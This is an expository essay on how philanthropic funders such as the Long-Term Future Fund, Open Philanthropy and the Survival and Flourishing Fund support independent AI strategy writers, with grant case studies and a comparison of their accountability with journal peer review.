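# Philanthropic funding of independent AI strategy writers and where they publish

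## What a grant asks of a writer, and what a journal asks

AI strategy writing, which includes forecasting, covers how artificial intelligence will develop, what risks and choices follow, and what governments, companies or funders should do about them. Some of it comes from universities, government offices and AI companies, but a good deal comes from independent writers who live on grants, donations or subscriptions. Since the mid-2010s, a few philanthropic funders have paid for much of these writers' time. Most of the early funders came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The writing tends to appear on websites, in newsletters and on two public discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, where readers criticise it in the comments.

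AI strategy writers try to answer questions like one that a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) in a public session on the EA Forum. The fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals. The reader asked how likely it was that the first "transformative" AI, roughly AI that remakes the economy, would come from a company that did not yet exist or had barely begun to raise money. One manager said about 40 per cent, and perhaps 20 per cent if such AI arrived within twenty years. No experiment could settle the question, and the manager argued partly from how quickly technology companies rise and fall. The answer matters in practice because a government that believed it would hesitate to write rules only for the firms already leading.

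### How a university holds a researcher to account

A university researcher with an argument of this kind sends a manuscript to a journal. An editor may reject it at once or send it for peer review, in which other specialists, usually two or three and usually unpaid, write assessments. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or sends it back for changes. In computer science, the big conferences also run peer review, but on a fixed timetable, while a journal can take a year or more. Reviewers judge whether the claims follow from the evidence, whether the author knows the earlier work and whether the result is new enough to publish.

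Once the paper is out, universities judge its author using citation metrics, which are based on how often later papers cite the author's work. A common one, the h-index, is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 40, 12, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. Hiring and promotion committees look at the publication list, letters from outside specialists and often the metrics. The panel deciding on the next research grant will want to know what the last one produced.

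The judges change from stage to stage, but they all look at published papers. A report on a website counts for little in this system, even if many officials read it. Citations are also a flawed measure, because they reflect attention from other researchers, and a paper can collect hundreds because people keep refuting it.

A board member of IGDORE, a virtual institute that administers academic grants for independent researchers, said in the LTFF session that people without a PhD or publications may find such grants hard to get.

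### An open-ended grant from application to renewal

An open-ended grant pays for time or general running costs without requiring a specific publication. The LTFF, which opened in 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026, illustrates how such grants usually work.

*Get funding for your high-impact project*, the application page of EA Funds, which housed the Long Term Future Fund (LTFF), advertises grants of $1,000 to $500,000 and an application form that takes less than an hour. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* reports that in mid-2020 five managers handled about 50 applications in each of three yearly rounds. They scored applications from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and funded those that averaged at least 2.5. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers planned to continue part-time, uses a similar process. According to its *Our grantmaking process*,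 one manager investigates the application, writes an assessment and gives a score, and then colleagues read the assessment and add their own scores.

Averaging the scores gives enthusiasm extra weight. Suppose five managers score an application 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2.6 and the writer gets the grant, although three of the five scored the project below the funding threshold. In the 2020 session, the head of EA Funds defended letting an excited minority get a grant approved as long as nobody else objects strongly.

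One fund manager said that when scoring applicants who came from technical PhDs in other fields, they checked how impressive the applicants' work was by the standards of that field, their credentials and what their references said. The manager also put a lot of weight on the proposal and on a conversation with the applicant. The manager's reasons for refusal included earlier research that did not seem very good, an untested applicant whom no trusted reference would vouch for, and a plan to write for a particular audience that the manager expected would not receive the writing well.

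Academic standing helps an applicant but does not guarantee a grant. The LTFF turned down a professor with tens of thousands of citations, largely because the project had too little to do with the fund's aims. Recommendations from people the fund's managers trusted could matter more. In 2019 the fund paid for a research assistant for Shahar Avin, who was developing role-playing exercises for AI strategy research. Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) gives two reasons: the managers thought well of Avin's past work, and "multiple people we trust" had recommended the grant. Such recommendations are the closest thing in the process to a referee's report, but they concern a person and arrive before the work exists. Explicit calculation plays a smaller part. One guess, in a reply to a reader's question under Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future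 Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), was that managers estimated costs and benefits explicitly for 5 to 20 per cent of grants.

Legal checks, paperwork and payment follow approval, and then the writer gets on with the work. The fund might also publish a grant write-up explaining why it made the grant, though EA Funds' *Apply for Funding* let applicants choose whether one appeared.

LTFF did little follow-up on its grants. Every grantee had to submit a progress report, but the managers described it as a record of how the money had been spent. They evaluated past work in detail only when a grantee applied for renewal. Otherwise they looked back informally, mostly at grants that had been controversial or had gone unusually well or badly, because studying every small grant closely would not have been worth the effort. They also had no formal procedure for writing down in advance what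 would count as success. One manager, who had tried to make useful forecasts of this sort for LessWrong, said a single set took five to ten hours.

The funder was most likely to read finished work closely when a writer applied for renewal, and its managers set a higher standard for renewals than for first grants. Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, met that standard in 2020 after receiving a first grant in 2019. A writer who never asked for more money might never have their work examined this way. A journal can reject a manuscript by a distinguished university researcher on full salary, whereas an LTFF grantee who had passed the first vote could publish a weak essay immediately.

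### Larger funders and the SFF's ranking process

The largest funder in the field is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It had directed more than $4 billion across all causes by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving*. Its grants were seldom small enough to suit a lone writer. An LTFF manager said in 2020 that it very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* says that the organisation finds most of its grants through its own research, though it also runs a number of open calls. Organisations that it invites to apply must submit a two-year budget, a list of past achievements, and goals with "key results" for measuring progress. An institute could offer journal papers or reports for officials as its key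 results.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) draws mainly on the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It organises rounds in which evaluators, called recommenders, advise funders, but strictly speaking it makes no grants. Tallinn designed the method with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. According to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, they named it the S-process, with "S" for "simulation".

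Each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. A recommender's ranking of the applications changes as money goes out, because once the favourite has enough, the next dollar does more good elsewhere. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far to defer to each. An app then simulates where the money would go under different divisions of the budget. The recommenders meet, vote on which applications to discuss and revise their figures. At the end the funder can still change the result.

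Suppose a funder lets Anna direct $600,000 and Ben $400,000, and Anna ranks a newsletter first while Ben ranks it last. A committee voting together might give the newsletter nothing, but here it can draw on Anna's share without Ben's consent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wants this outcome, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In that round, twelve recommenders worked in three separate groups, called "tracks". The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, received a recommendation of $505,000 for "general support". The Freedom track contributed $352,000, the Main track $71,000 and the Fairness track nothing; the other $82,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's curves.

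Two of the recommenders in 2024, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, are widely read bloggers on AI. They have the advantage of knowing the writing, but they may also be colleagues of the applicants. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that it would distribute much of its remaining money through a new platform built on the S-process, a reader commented under the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that, in so small a field, many recipients would surely be friends or former colleagues of those allocating the money. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone admitted it. Reviewers in small academic fields have the same difficulty, but the journal editor who picks them can at least search more widely.

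After paying a grant, the SFF asks for even less than the LTFF did. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), it generally does not track what grantees do, and it sets no reporting requirements, although the body that pays out the grant may set some. An individual needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that agrees to receive the money on the writer's behalf. A round takes six to eight months, which is no faster than many journals.

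### Hits-based giving

The policy behind this light supervision is hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy adopted the phrase in 2016, and *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* summarises the idea as a portfolio in which 90 per cent of grants may achieve nothing and the rest justify the whole. Suppose a fund pays ten writers $50,000 each. Nine produce nothing that anyone uses, and the tenth persuades a government to drop a dangerous plan. If that is worth more than $500,000, the fund has done well. A rule that every grant must show results might have excluded the tenth writer too.

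The policy also allows grants with no visible output. One LTFF manager explained that paying a capable person to find out whether AI safety research suits them can be worth the money, because if it does, the fund has in a sense paid for a whole career. On that view, the essays written during the grant hardly matter. Private advice to an official also produces no publication.

Nine failures out of ten could mean that hits-based giving is working as expected or that the funder has poor judgement, so somebody has to count the hits. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a later post by a reader of Karnofsky's, proposed a study to do so and offered $1,500 for carrying it out. In the 2020 session, an LTFF manager knew of no rejected application that had turned out really well, but had not checked systematically. Venture capitalists, whose example these funders like to cite, eventually learn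 what their companies sell for, but funders of AI strategy writing get no comparable result. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that some of the risks may only show themselves in the future, which leaves funders with little feedback on which strategies work. The worst outcomes also differ, since a start-up investor can usually lose no more than the investment, while the AI Risk Mitigation Fund warns that a bad grant can do active harm.

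A fund can still explain its grants publicly. In its 2026 announcement of a successor to the LTFF, EA Funds told readers to expect most grants to return little or nothing, and promised quarterly public reports on what it funds and why. Such reports would let outsiders examine the choice of grants, but they would not check the arguments in a grantee's essay, as peer review does.

### Four questions for every case

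The cases can be compared by what the grant required, whom the writing addressed, where it appeared, and who checked it. Besides reviewers, colleagues may read a draft, forum users may criticize a post in detail after publication, and an author or funder may pay for a commissioned review, in which a chosen outside expert assesses the work without a journal's involvement. Some work may not be checked by anyone.

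Funders do not ask independent writers for journal papers, but that alone does not show that grants changed where those writers publish. The most direct evidence would come from comparing where the same author published before and after a grant. If someone wrote for journals before the grant and for a website afterwards, on the same subjects, the grant is a plausible cause, though leaving a university at the same time could have had the same effect. If the author was already posting on LessWrong, the grant only kept that habit going. This second pattern should be common, because funds that rely on past work and trusted references will tend to pick people their circle already reads.

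Another useful comparison is between groups supported by the same funder. In its 2024 round, the SFF recommended general support for the AI Futures Project, the magazine *Palladium*, and research groups at Brown, Vanderbilt and Berkeley. The terms were much the same for all of them, so if the university groups submit their work to journals and the others do not, the terms cannot explain the difference.

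A funder may also have preferences that it never writes into a grant. When asked in 2020 what they would do with a billion dollars, one LTFF manager imagined paying researchers who worked mainly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, with a new system of peer evaluation to keep them accountable. In the same session, the head of EA Funds wanted to pay journals' open-access fees so that more people would read and cite the papers. A writer hoping for renewal could have inferred either preference. The best test of a grant's effect on where people publish would compare where applicants who scored just above 2.5 and those who scored just below published over the next few years. This would require the names and scores of rejected applicants.

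## Long-Term Future Fund grants to individual writers

In early 2019 Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money to work independently on AI forecasting and strategy. The fund gave her $30,000. The LTFF's *April 2019* (2019) lists her grant among 21 worth $875,150 in total and explains what the fund's managers hoped the grants would achieve.

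### Tegan McCaslin's two grants

McCaslin's application listed some possible projects but didn't commit her to any. She planned to briefly brainstorm more ideas, spend a few hours testing whether each looked workable, and then choose by importance, tractability and neglectedness, the criteria that effective altruists commonly use to compare projects. She also hoped to work with or under more senior strategy researchers, and expected her topics to depend on who they were.

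Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, gave two reasons for it. The first was that McCaslin had built trust over several years among people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). An equally able outsider would need a few years to get to know that community and earn its trust, so Habryka thought it more efficient to help McCaslin find the right place in it. The second was that the grant would give McCaslin enough money to live on while looking for that place. Salaries in the field had long been low, he wrote, and people who left a job that had not worked out soon had to chase short-term income when they should have been learning and doing research.

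Her research was at most the third reason for the grant. Habryka had read a little of it and found it thorough and promising, but he wrote that this brief assessment was not why he recommended funding her. If she applied again in six months for more funding to work independently, he would want to spend much more time reading her output and to ask how she had chosen her questions and exactly how they related to forecasting AI progress.

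Habryka stated one rule for the grantees he wrote about, which was that the money "should be spent on the project they applied for in some fashion". The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that handled the fund's legal side, could add legal restrictions. Habryka's descriptions of how he hoped grantees would use the money were meant only to explain his reasoning. McCaslin's project was so loosely defined that the rule excluded very little. She could have written a journal article, a series of blog posts or a private memo, or spent the months on ideas that led nowhere.

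McCaslin received a second grant, of $40,000, in a round that Habryka (2019) dates to 22 November 2019, eight months after the fund paid out her first. Habryka explained that by then she had worked with other researchers he trusted, and he had received enough good testimonials to be comfortable with a second grant. She had also sent the fund some early drafts. One, which she planned to publish soon, compared evolution, treated as an optimisation process, with current deep learning systems. Habryka thought both this draft and another, on forecasting technology ten or more years ahead, were promising.

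Somebody at the fund did look at McCaslin's work before renewing her grant, as he had promised, but it is harder to tell how closely. The explanation the Long-Term Future Fund posted in January 2020 has only one paragraph on McCaslin, which doesn't cover how she chose her questions. Habryka apologised for keeping all the explanations brief, which he put down to a lack of time, and hoped to publish fuller ones later.

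He named no finished publication from the first grant and did not say where the comparison of evolution and deep learning would appear. The public case for giving McCaslin $70,000 over two rounds therefore rested on her standing in the community, other people's opinions of her and drafts that outsiders could not read. That may have been good evidence, but readers could not judge the research for themselves until she published it.

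The fund later recruited managers better able to judge such drafts. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) introduced two new managers, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, and said the fund had sought strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research so it could evaluate grants in those areas more carefully. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, so she could assess a forecasting draft much as a specialist reviewer would, though the author might well be a former colleague.

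### Forecasters, students and a collaborator

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software, received $70,000 in the same round as McCaslin's first grant, on top of an earlier $20,000. He proposed to measure his progress in the short term by how many people used his software and how many upvotes his posts received on LessWrong, and he hoped to set up proper evaluations later. Upvotes were the closest thing to citation metrics in these applications, but they are a weaker measure because a reader can give one in a second without having used the work. Habryka, who recommended this grant too, worked on LessWrong himself. He liked that Gooen wrote up his thinking for the community, because others could build on it even if the software found no users, as had happened with one of Gooen's earlier products.

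Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who were doing independent theoretical research on AI safety. He wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the same kind of theory, would assess the quality of their work. No such assessor was named in McCaslin's write-up. Zhu's arrangement resembles a commissioned review, but the reviewers had a tie to the funder, as the Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $50,000 in the same round. Zhu also disclosed that he had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan.

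The following year, Nuño Sempere received $41,337 for a year of independent research on forecasting and on "optimal paths to improve the long-term future", according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020). He was to work on forecasting with Gooen, and on the timing of philanthropy with Phil Trammell, an Oxford researcher. For the philanthropy project, Sempere was modelling how a social movement should best divide its money over time between spending, investing and recruiting, and its members' time between doing its work directly, earning money for it and recruiting others. He had begun this work as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

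Matt Wage, who wrote up the grant, was most hopeful about this part. He relied on references, particularly one from Trammell, who thought it could usefully extend his own research. Trammell probably understood the model better than anyone at the fund, but he also stood to gain a collaborator paid by the fund. As with McCaslin's grant, the write-up listed no required publications for Sempere.

David Bernard's proposal, in the same round, looked much more like an application to a research council. Bernard, a doctoral student at the Paris School of Economics, asked for up to $55,000 to test how well people predict the effects of an action as the time horizon grows. Most forecasting research tests predictions about the state of the world, such as how many children in a district will finish school in a given year. Bernard wanted to test impact forecasts, which predict the difference an action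 makes, such as how many more children will finish if a charity pays their fees. He planned to collect forecasts for randomised trials in the social sciences, in which chance decides who receives the help, and compare the forecasts with the effects researchers had measured one to twenty years later.

Habryka was unsure that trials were the best material and thought Bernard might find little. He backed the study because the best-known research on forecasting, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, covered only a few years ahead, while people who hope to improve the distant future need to know how far ahead anyone can forecast. Oxford researchers had also given Bernard good references, and Habryka rated a talk and a paper of his highly.

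Some of the money went to people who stayed at universities. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes $36,982 for Sören Mindermann, who was starting a PhD in machine learning at Oxford with a second supervisor for AI strategy. His stipend was £15,000 a year, and he wanted to roughly double it so he would stop losing time to cheap travel, slow health care and comparing prices. Habryka said he was not very excited about the strategy supervisor's group, but he trusted other researchers at the institute that housed it. The fund did not check Mindermann's work, but his university examiners would.

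Habryka's November 2019 round, which included McCaslin's renewal, funded journal articles, a technical report and popular writing. Jaspreet Pannu received $18,000 to turn an internal report on antiviral drugs into two peer-reviewed papers. Kyle Fish received $30,000 for a technical report on biosecurity, and suggested counting the people who changed career or technical focus after using it. Jason Crawford received $25,000 to write about the history of technological progress for the public, and Habryka thought Crawford had a good chance of becoming a highly influential public writer. The applicants had chosen these forms themselves, though none of the three was mainly an AI strategy writer.

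Habryka described his influence as small. In August 2019 he wrote that for almost every grant he had ideas about how the applicant could do better, and could think of other projects he would rather fund. But he could only choose among the people who applied, and he had little time to advise them. He was also unsure he wanted applicants to tailor their plans to what excited him.

In an addendum to the August write-ups, Habryka explained how he thought about funding AI alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He argued that technical academics have a strong incentive to write obscurely and to impress with mathematics. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who complained that a paper on interrupting AI systems had lost its caveats on the way into a mainstream journal. Yudkowsky advised researchers who wanted to get real work done to avoid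 academic incentives, including peer review by outsiders. Many of Habryka's examples of well-judged writing were posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong.

An applicant who read this could guess which venue the manager liked. But the complaint was about mathematical research, and strategy essays rarely contain much mathematics. The fund also does not seem to have given up on journals. In the same round, it gave Chris Chambers $36,635 to promote Registered Reports, a format in which journals review a study's plan before anyone knows its results.

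### A reader asks why the grantees are hard to find

In a comment under the August 2019 write-ups, a reader pointed out that most of the fund's grantees were not easy to find on LessWrong, which suggests that the fund was not simply paying people to post there. Of the independent AI safety researchers funded in April and August, the reader knew of only two with much of an online presence, Alex Turner and David Manheim, though others might have been using pseudonyms. The reader would have given the money to people who left interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five, including John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger.

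The reader suggested that the online writers might not have been applying, or that the private applicants might have been better or had stronger credentials. The reader also suggested that the managers might have been easier to persuade in person, or might not have followed online discussions closely.

Habryka replied that the main reason was a lack of applications from people who took part in online discussions, the group he too was most excited about. He added that he and the reader might also disagree about which online contributions showed competence. Some of the grantees had come to the fund through Zhu, who had done a lot of networking among people interested in alignment, which finds somewhat different people.

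Jan Kulveit, another commenter, thought a simpler explanation was that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on these sites. He expected Habryka, if anything, to favour people who liked LessWrong. He also thought people at private research retreats were better, on average, than those who posted.

One of the five people the reader had named also commented. This writer had applied to the fund once, without much effort, and been rejected. The writer had no references, and suspected that isolated people often post online because they have no colleagues to give them feedback, and lack references for the same reason. If so, a process that relies on references will tend to miss some of the people whose work is easiest to inspect. The writer also criticized researchers who took grants and posted nothing, acknowledging that writing things up is hard but arguing that others cannot build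 on private notes, and that a forum post already takes less work than an academic paper.

John Wentworth received $30,000 in the next round. Habryka cited strong testimonials and said a main reason for the grant was Wentworth's active posting of ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had responded in substance. Their public comments served partly as peer review of ideas that anyone could read. The grant did not bring Wentworth to the forum, however, because he was already posting there.

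The reader had asked about AI safety research in general, most of which is technical, and one thread is not a representative sample. Still, the thread suggests that LTFF grants did not routinely lead to forum posts. Many of the people the fund supported had published little that even an attentive reader of the forums could find.

### What became of the grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere tried to find out what the grants of November 2018 and April 2019 had achieved. At least two years had passed, long enough for most projects to have produced something. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done this.

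He deliberately kept his method quick, briefly searching Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and drawing what conclusions he could. He consulted few other people, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could learn from public information. He then sorted 23 grants, worth $803,650, by outcome.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
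| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Sempere could find very little about the six grants in the last category, which made up 36 per cent of the money. They averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the grants he could judge, so small sums to beginners do not explain the lack of information.

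At first he was inclined to count silence as failure. He changed his mind after following up some of the cases, because several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. These grants had no equivalent of a university department's publication list, and a web search could not show whether a writer had done nothing or had sent a good memo to three people.

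If all six of those uncertain grants failed, 11 of the 23 grants (48 per cent) did at least as well as expected. If all six went well, 17 did (74 per cent). Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the pessimistic figure by money (41 per cent) than to the one by number of grants (48 per cent). Part of him found this rate disappointing, but he allowed that it might mean the managers were taking about the right amount of risk for a fund practising hits-based giving.

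The meaning of "expected" is also unclear here. There were no success criteria on record, and Sempere found the reasons for some grants opaque, so he had to infer what the fund had hoped for.

Sempere published only two of his verdicts. The first was on a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when he received the grant. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He estimated the cost at roughly 7 cents a view, assuming the fund paid once a year, but added that it mattered more whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which nobody had measured. The second verdict was on a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga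 going until it could support itself, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

Neither of those grants paid for AI strategy writing. One of the rounds Sempere studied included McCaslin's first grant, but he published no verdict on it. He showed a full version of his evaluation, covering each grantee, to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't make it public because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and because some of his judgements were speculative and might be wrong. Journal reviewers also write in private, but the papers they approve are published.

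Sempere had received an LTFF grant the year before. The idea for the study came from Gooen, who had received $70,000 in one of the rounds under study and was a partner in Sempere's funded research. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because he saw a possible conflict of interest. That was the right thing to do, but it excluded almost a fifth of the money from the evaluation.

He also observed that grantees who already had experience of the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This suggested a model in which people work for free until they have shown they can do the work, and a funder pays them afterwards. He noted that the model has drawbacks but did not spell them out. An obvious one is that only writers who can afford to work unpaid will get as far as being funded.

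### Grants without names

Some later grants would have been even harder for an evaluator to trace. In 2020 the fund heard that its public write-ups might be discouraging people from applying. The managers already showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, and they now also offered either to pass an application to private donors who published nothing or to make the grant anonymously.

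The Long-Term Future Fund made its first anonymous grant in November of that year, giving up to $40,000 to a doctoral student in technical AI safety whose university salary did not cover a new laptop. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, acknowledged that anonymity made it harder for donors to hold the fund to account. To compensate, the fund asked Rohin Shah, a well-known AI safety researcher outside the fund, to review the decision. Shah thought the grant was clearly good enough, with a minor worry that the student might leave safety research after graduating. The review was a sensible precaution, and the fund rarely reported outside checks on its decisions. However, Shah was assessing the case for supporting a student rather than a finished piece of research.

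The managers offered the same options again in *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 Grant Recommendations* (2021), and many grantees asked for privacy over the next few years. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants, totalling $12.16 million, paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two recipients, who received $1.41 million, or nearly 12 per cent of the money, asked for no public report.

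The next report, *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), records that 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked the fund to leave out their names. Another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked it not to publish any report on their grants. Readers can see what the anonymous grants were for but cannot connect them to later essays or papers. For the other 13 grants, readers have only the number and the total.

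Grantees can have good reasons to ask for privacy. One fund manager explained on the EA Forum that effective altruism's reputation made it difficult to publicise the fund's grants for AI policy, governance and advocacy. Somebody who hopes to advise officials may not want a search for their name to bring up a grant from effective altruists. If such people asked for privacy more often than technical researchers did, the public record understates the fund's support for AI strategy work in particular, and a study of where its grantees publish would miss some of the most relevant people. The published totals do not break the private grants down by subject, so nobody outside the fund can check whether this happened.

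### The fund closes

By the time the LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, and McCaslin's second grant and Sempere's grant were both close to that.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for stopping. When the fund began in 2017, it had few competitors in AI safety, but other funders had since set up large programmes, and more money was coming from employees of AI companies. The managers also wanted to do other things. Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views of the field, because it leaves too little time for building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF had deliberately relied on people who did such work for most of the week and judged grants part-time.

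The legal burden also mattered, and it fell on the kind of grant that supports independent writers. The Long-Term Future Fund had found that many of the grants its managers cared about most were also the most trouble for CEA. Parikh's examples were grants to individuals, for-profit companies, and work close to policy and advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and carried legal or reputational risk, and over the years Parikh had begun to limit himself to grants CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

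About three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. The platform uses the SFF's method of dividing money between evaluators and planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Individuals can apply directly, without going through a registered charity. The LTFF's managers had already copied almost all of their open applications to the platform, with the applicants' permission. Habryka was to help distribute the LTFF's share, so in 2026 he could again evaluate writers whose work he had judged in 2019.

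The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the new Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up with a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and individuals can apply at any time. Parikh said EA Funds chose a new name because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team ought to earn its own reputation.

EA Funds asked readers to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports, the first of which is due before the end of 2026. The reports are to break down grants by subject and size, assess their impact and explain a representative selection. The fund will leave private grants out of its public database but include them in the totals. If it also gives the subjects of those private grants, outsiders will be able to see how much of its AI governance work is missing from the database.

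## AI Impacts and Epoch AI: one funder, web pages and papers

AI Impacts, where Tegan McCaslin worked before her LTFF grants, is a small research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. Grace, who studied philosophy and economics, still leads its research. Epoch AI, which measures trends such as the amount of computing power and data used in new AI models, is younger and much bigger. Open Philanthropy has supported both groups, mainly with general grants, so the grant terms probably don't explain why the groups published some of their work in journals and the rest on websites.

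### Six grants to AI Impacts

AI Impacts received six grants from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2023, totaling about $1.5 million. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, and most of the dates come from its pages on the individual grants. The date of the survey grant comes from *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, on the website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

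| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | $100,000 | General support over two years |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
| August 2023 | $345,000 | Expert survey on progress in AI |
| 2023 | $620,000 | General support over two years |
| Total | $1,511,893 | |

The grant write-ups are very short. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* covers the June 2022 grant in three sentences, which give the amount, the kind of question AI Impacts studies, and the date of the previous grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote only that the group planned to work on strategic questions about the potential risks of advanced AI. None of the general grants came with a public list of papers or pages to produce. By contrast, Habryka gave his reasons in his write-up of McCaslin's first grant.

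The first three grants were unusually small for Open Philanthropy. It called the 2018 grant "discretionary", its label for grants that staff could approve with less internal review. It names Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra as the investigators for the 2020 grant. Both were working on AI forecasting for Open Philanthropy at the time, so they could judge the research and were likely to read it.

Only Open Philanthropy's August 2023 grant paid for a particular project, a survey of experts. Open Philanthropy did not say where the results should appear, and it changed the grant amount in March 2024, after the survey was over. Its other 2023 grant, spread over two years, was again for general support. So was a $162,000 grant described in *AI Impacts* (2023) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology.

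### A library of web pages

Grace explained how AI Impacts works in a March 2022 post for prospective job applicants, which Longterm Wiki's *Why work at AI Impacts?* partly reproduces. The group breaks big questions into smaller ones until it reaches some that a researcher can answer. For example, how likely AI progress is to jump suddenly at around human level depends partly on how often other technologies have jumped, so one page is about whether penicillin caused a sudden change in the trend for syphilis. Each page ideally has its conclusion at the top and the reasoning underneath, and can draw on the conclusions of other pages.

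A medical journal would want an article on penicillin and syphilis to tell medical historians something new, but the AI Impacts page only has to help answer the question about technological jumps. If a historian found a mistake in the penicillin figures, Grace could also easily fix the page and then check whether the conclusions that depended on it still held. Journals print corrections too, but correcting one paper doesn't update the others that relied on it.

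AI Impacts gives a similar reason on its website. The group thought public discussion of the future of AI was fragmented and not very credible, so it wanted to set out the evidence and the disagreements clearly, in posts "intended to be continuously revised". It hoped to reach AI researchers, philanthropists who fund AI research, and policy-makers. A philanthropist who has to decide next month can use a provisional answer and probably wants to read the conclusion first.

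AI Impacts put opinions and informal guides to the research on a separate blog, and later added a wiki. It needed no outside approval to publish any of this. Readers could send corrections, but a page on a minor question may never have had a reader who knew enough to correct it.

The format also takes a lot of work to maintain, because a page that its authors promise to keep revising needs attention for years after a paper would be finished. Grace admitted in 2022 that the structure wasn't very obvious, because many of the trees of questions were still very incomplete. The money may have helped with maintenance, but it wasn't why Grace chose web pages, since she and Christiano had begun publishing them before Open Philanthropy's first grant.

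### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts is best known for its four surveys asking AI researchers when they expect machines to outperform people and how badly things could go. The last column of the table gives the year by which the respondents, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Answers collected | Responses | First report | 50 per cent chance by |
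|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Preprint, 2017 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | Blog post, 2022 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Preprint, January 2024 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | September 2026 | 2042 |

Grace and co-authors at Oxford and Yale published the first survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. In the AI Impacts *FAQ* she wrote in October 2025, Grace recalls that the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, when it was online as a preprint but not yet accepted by a journal.

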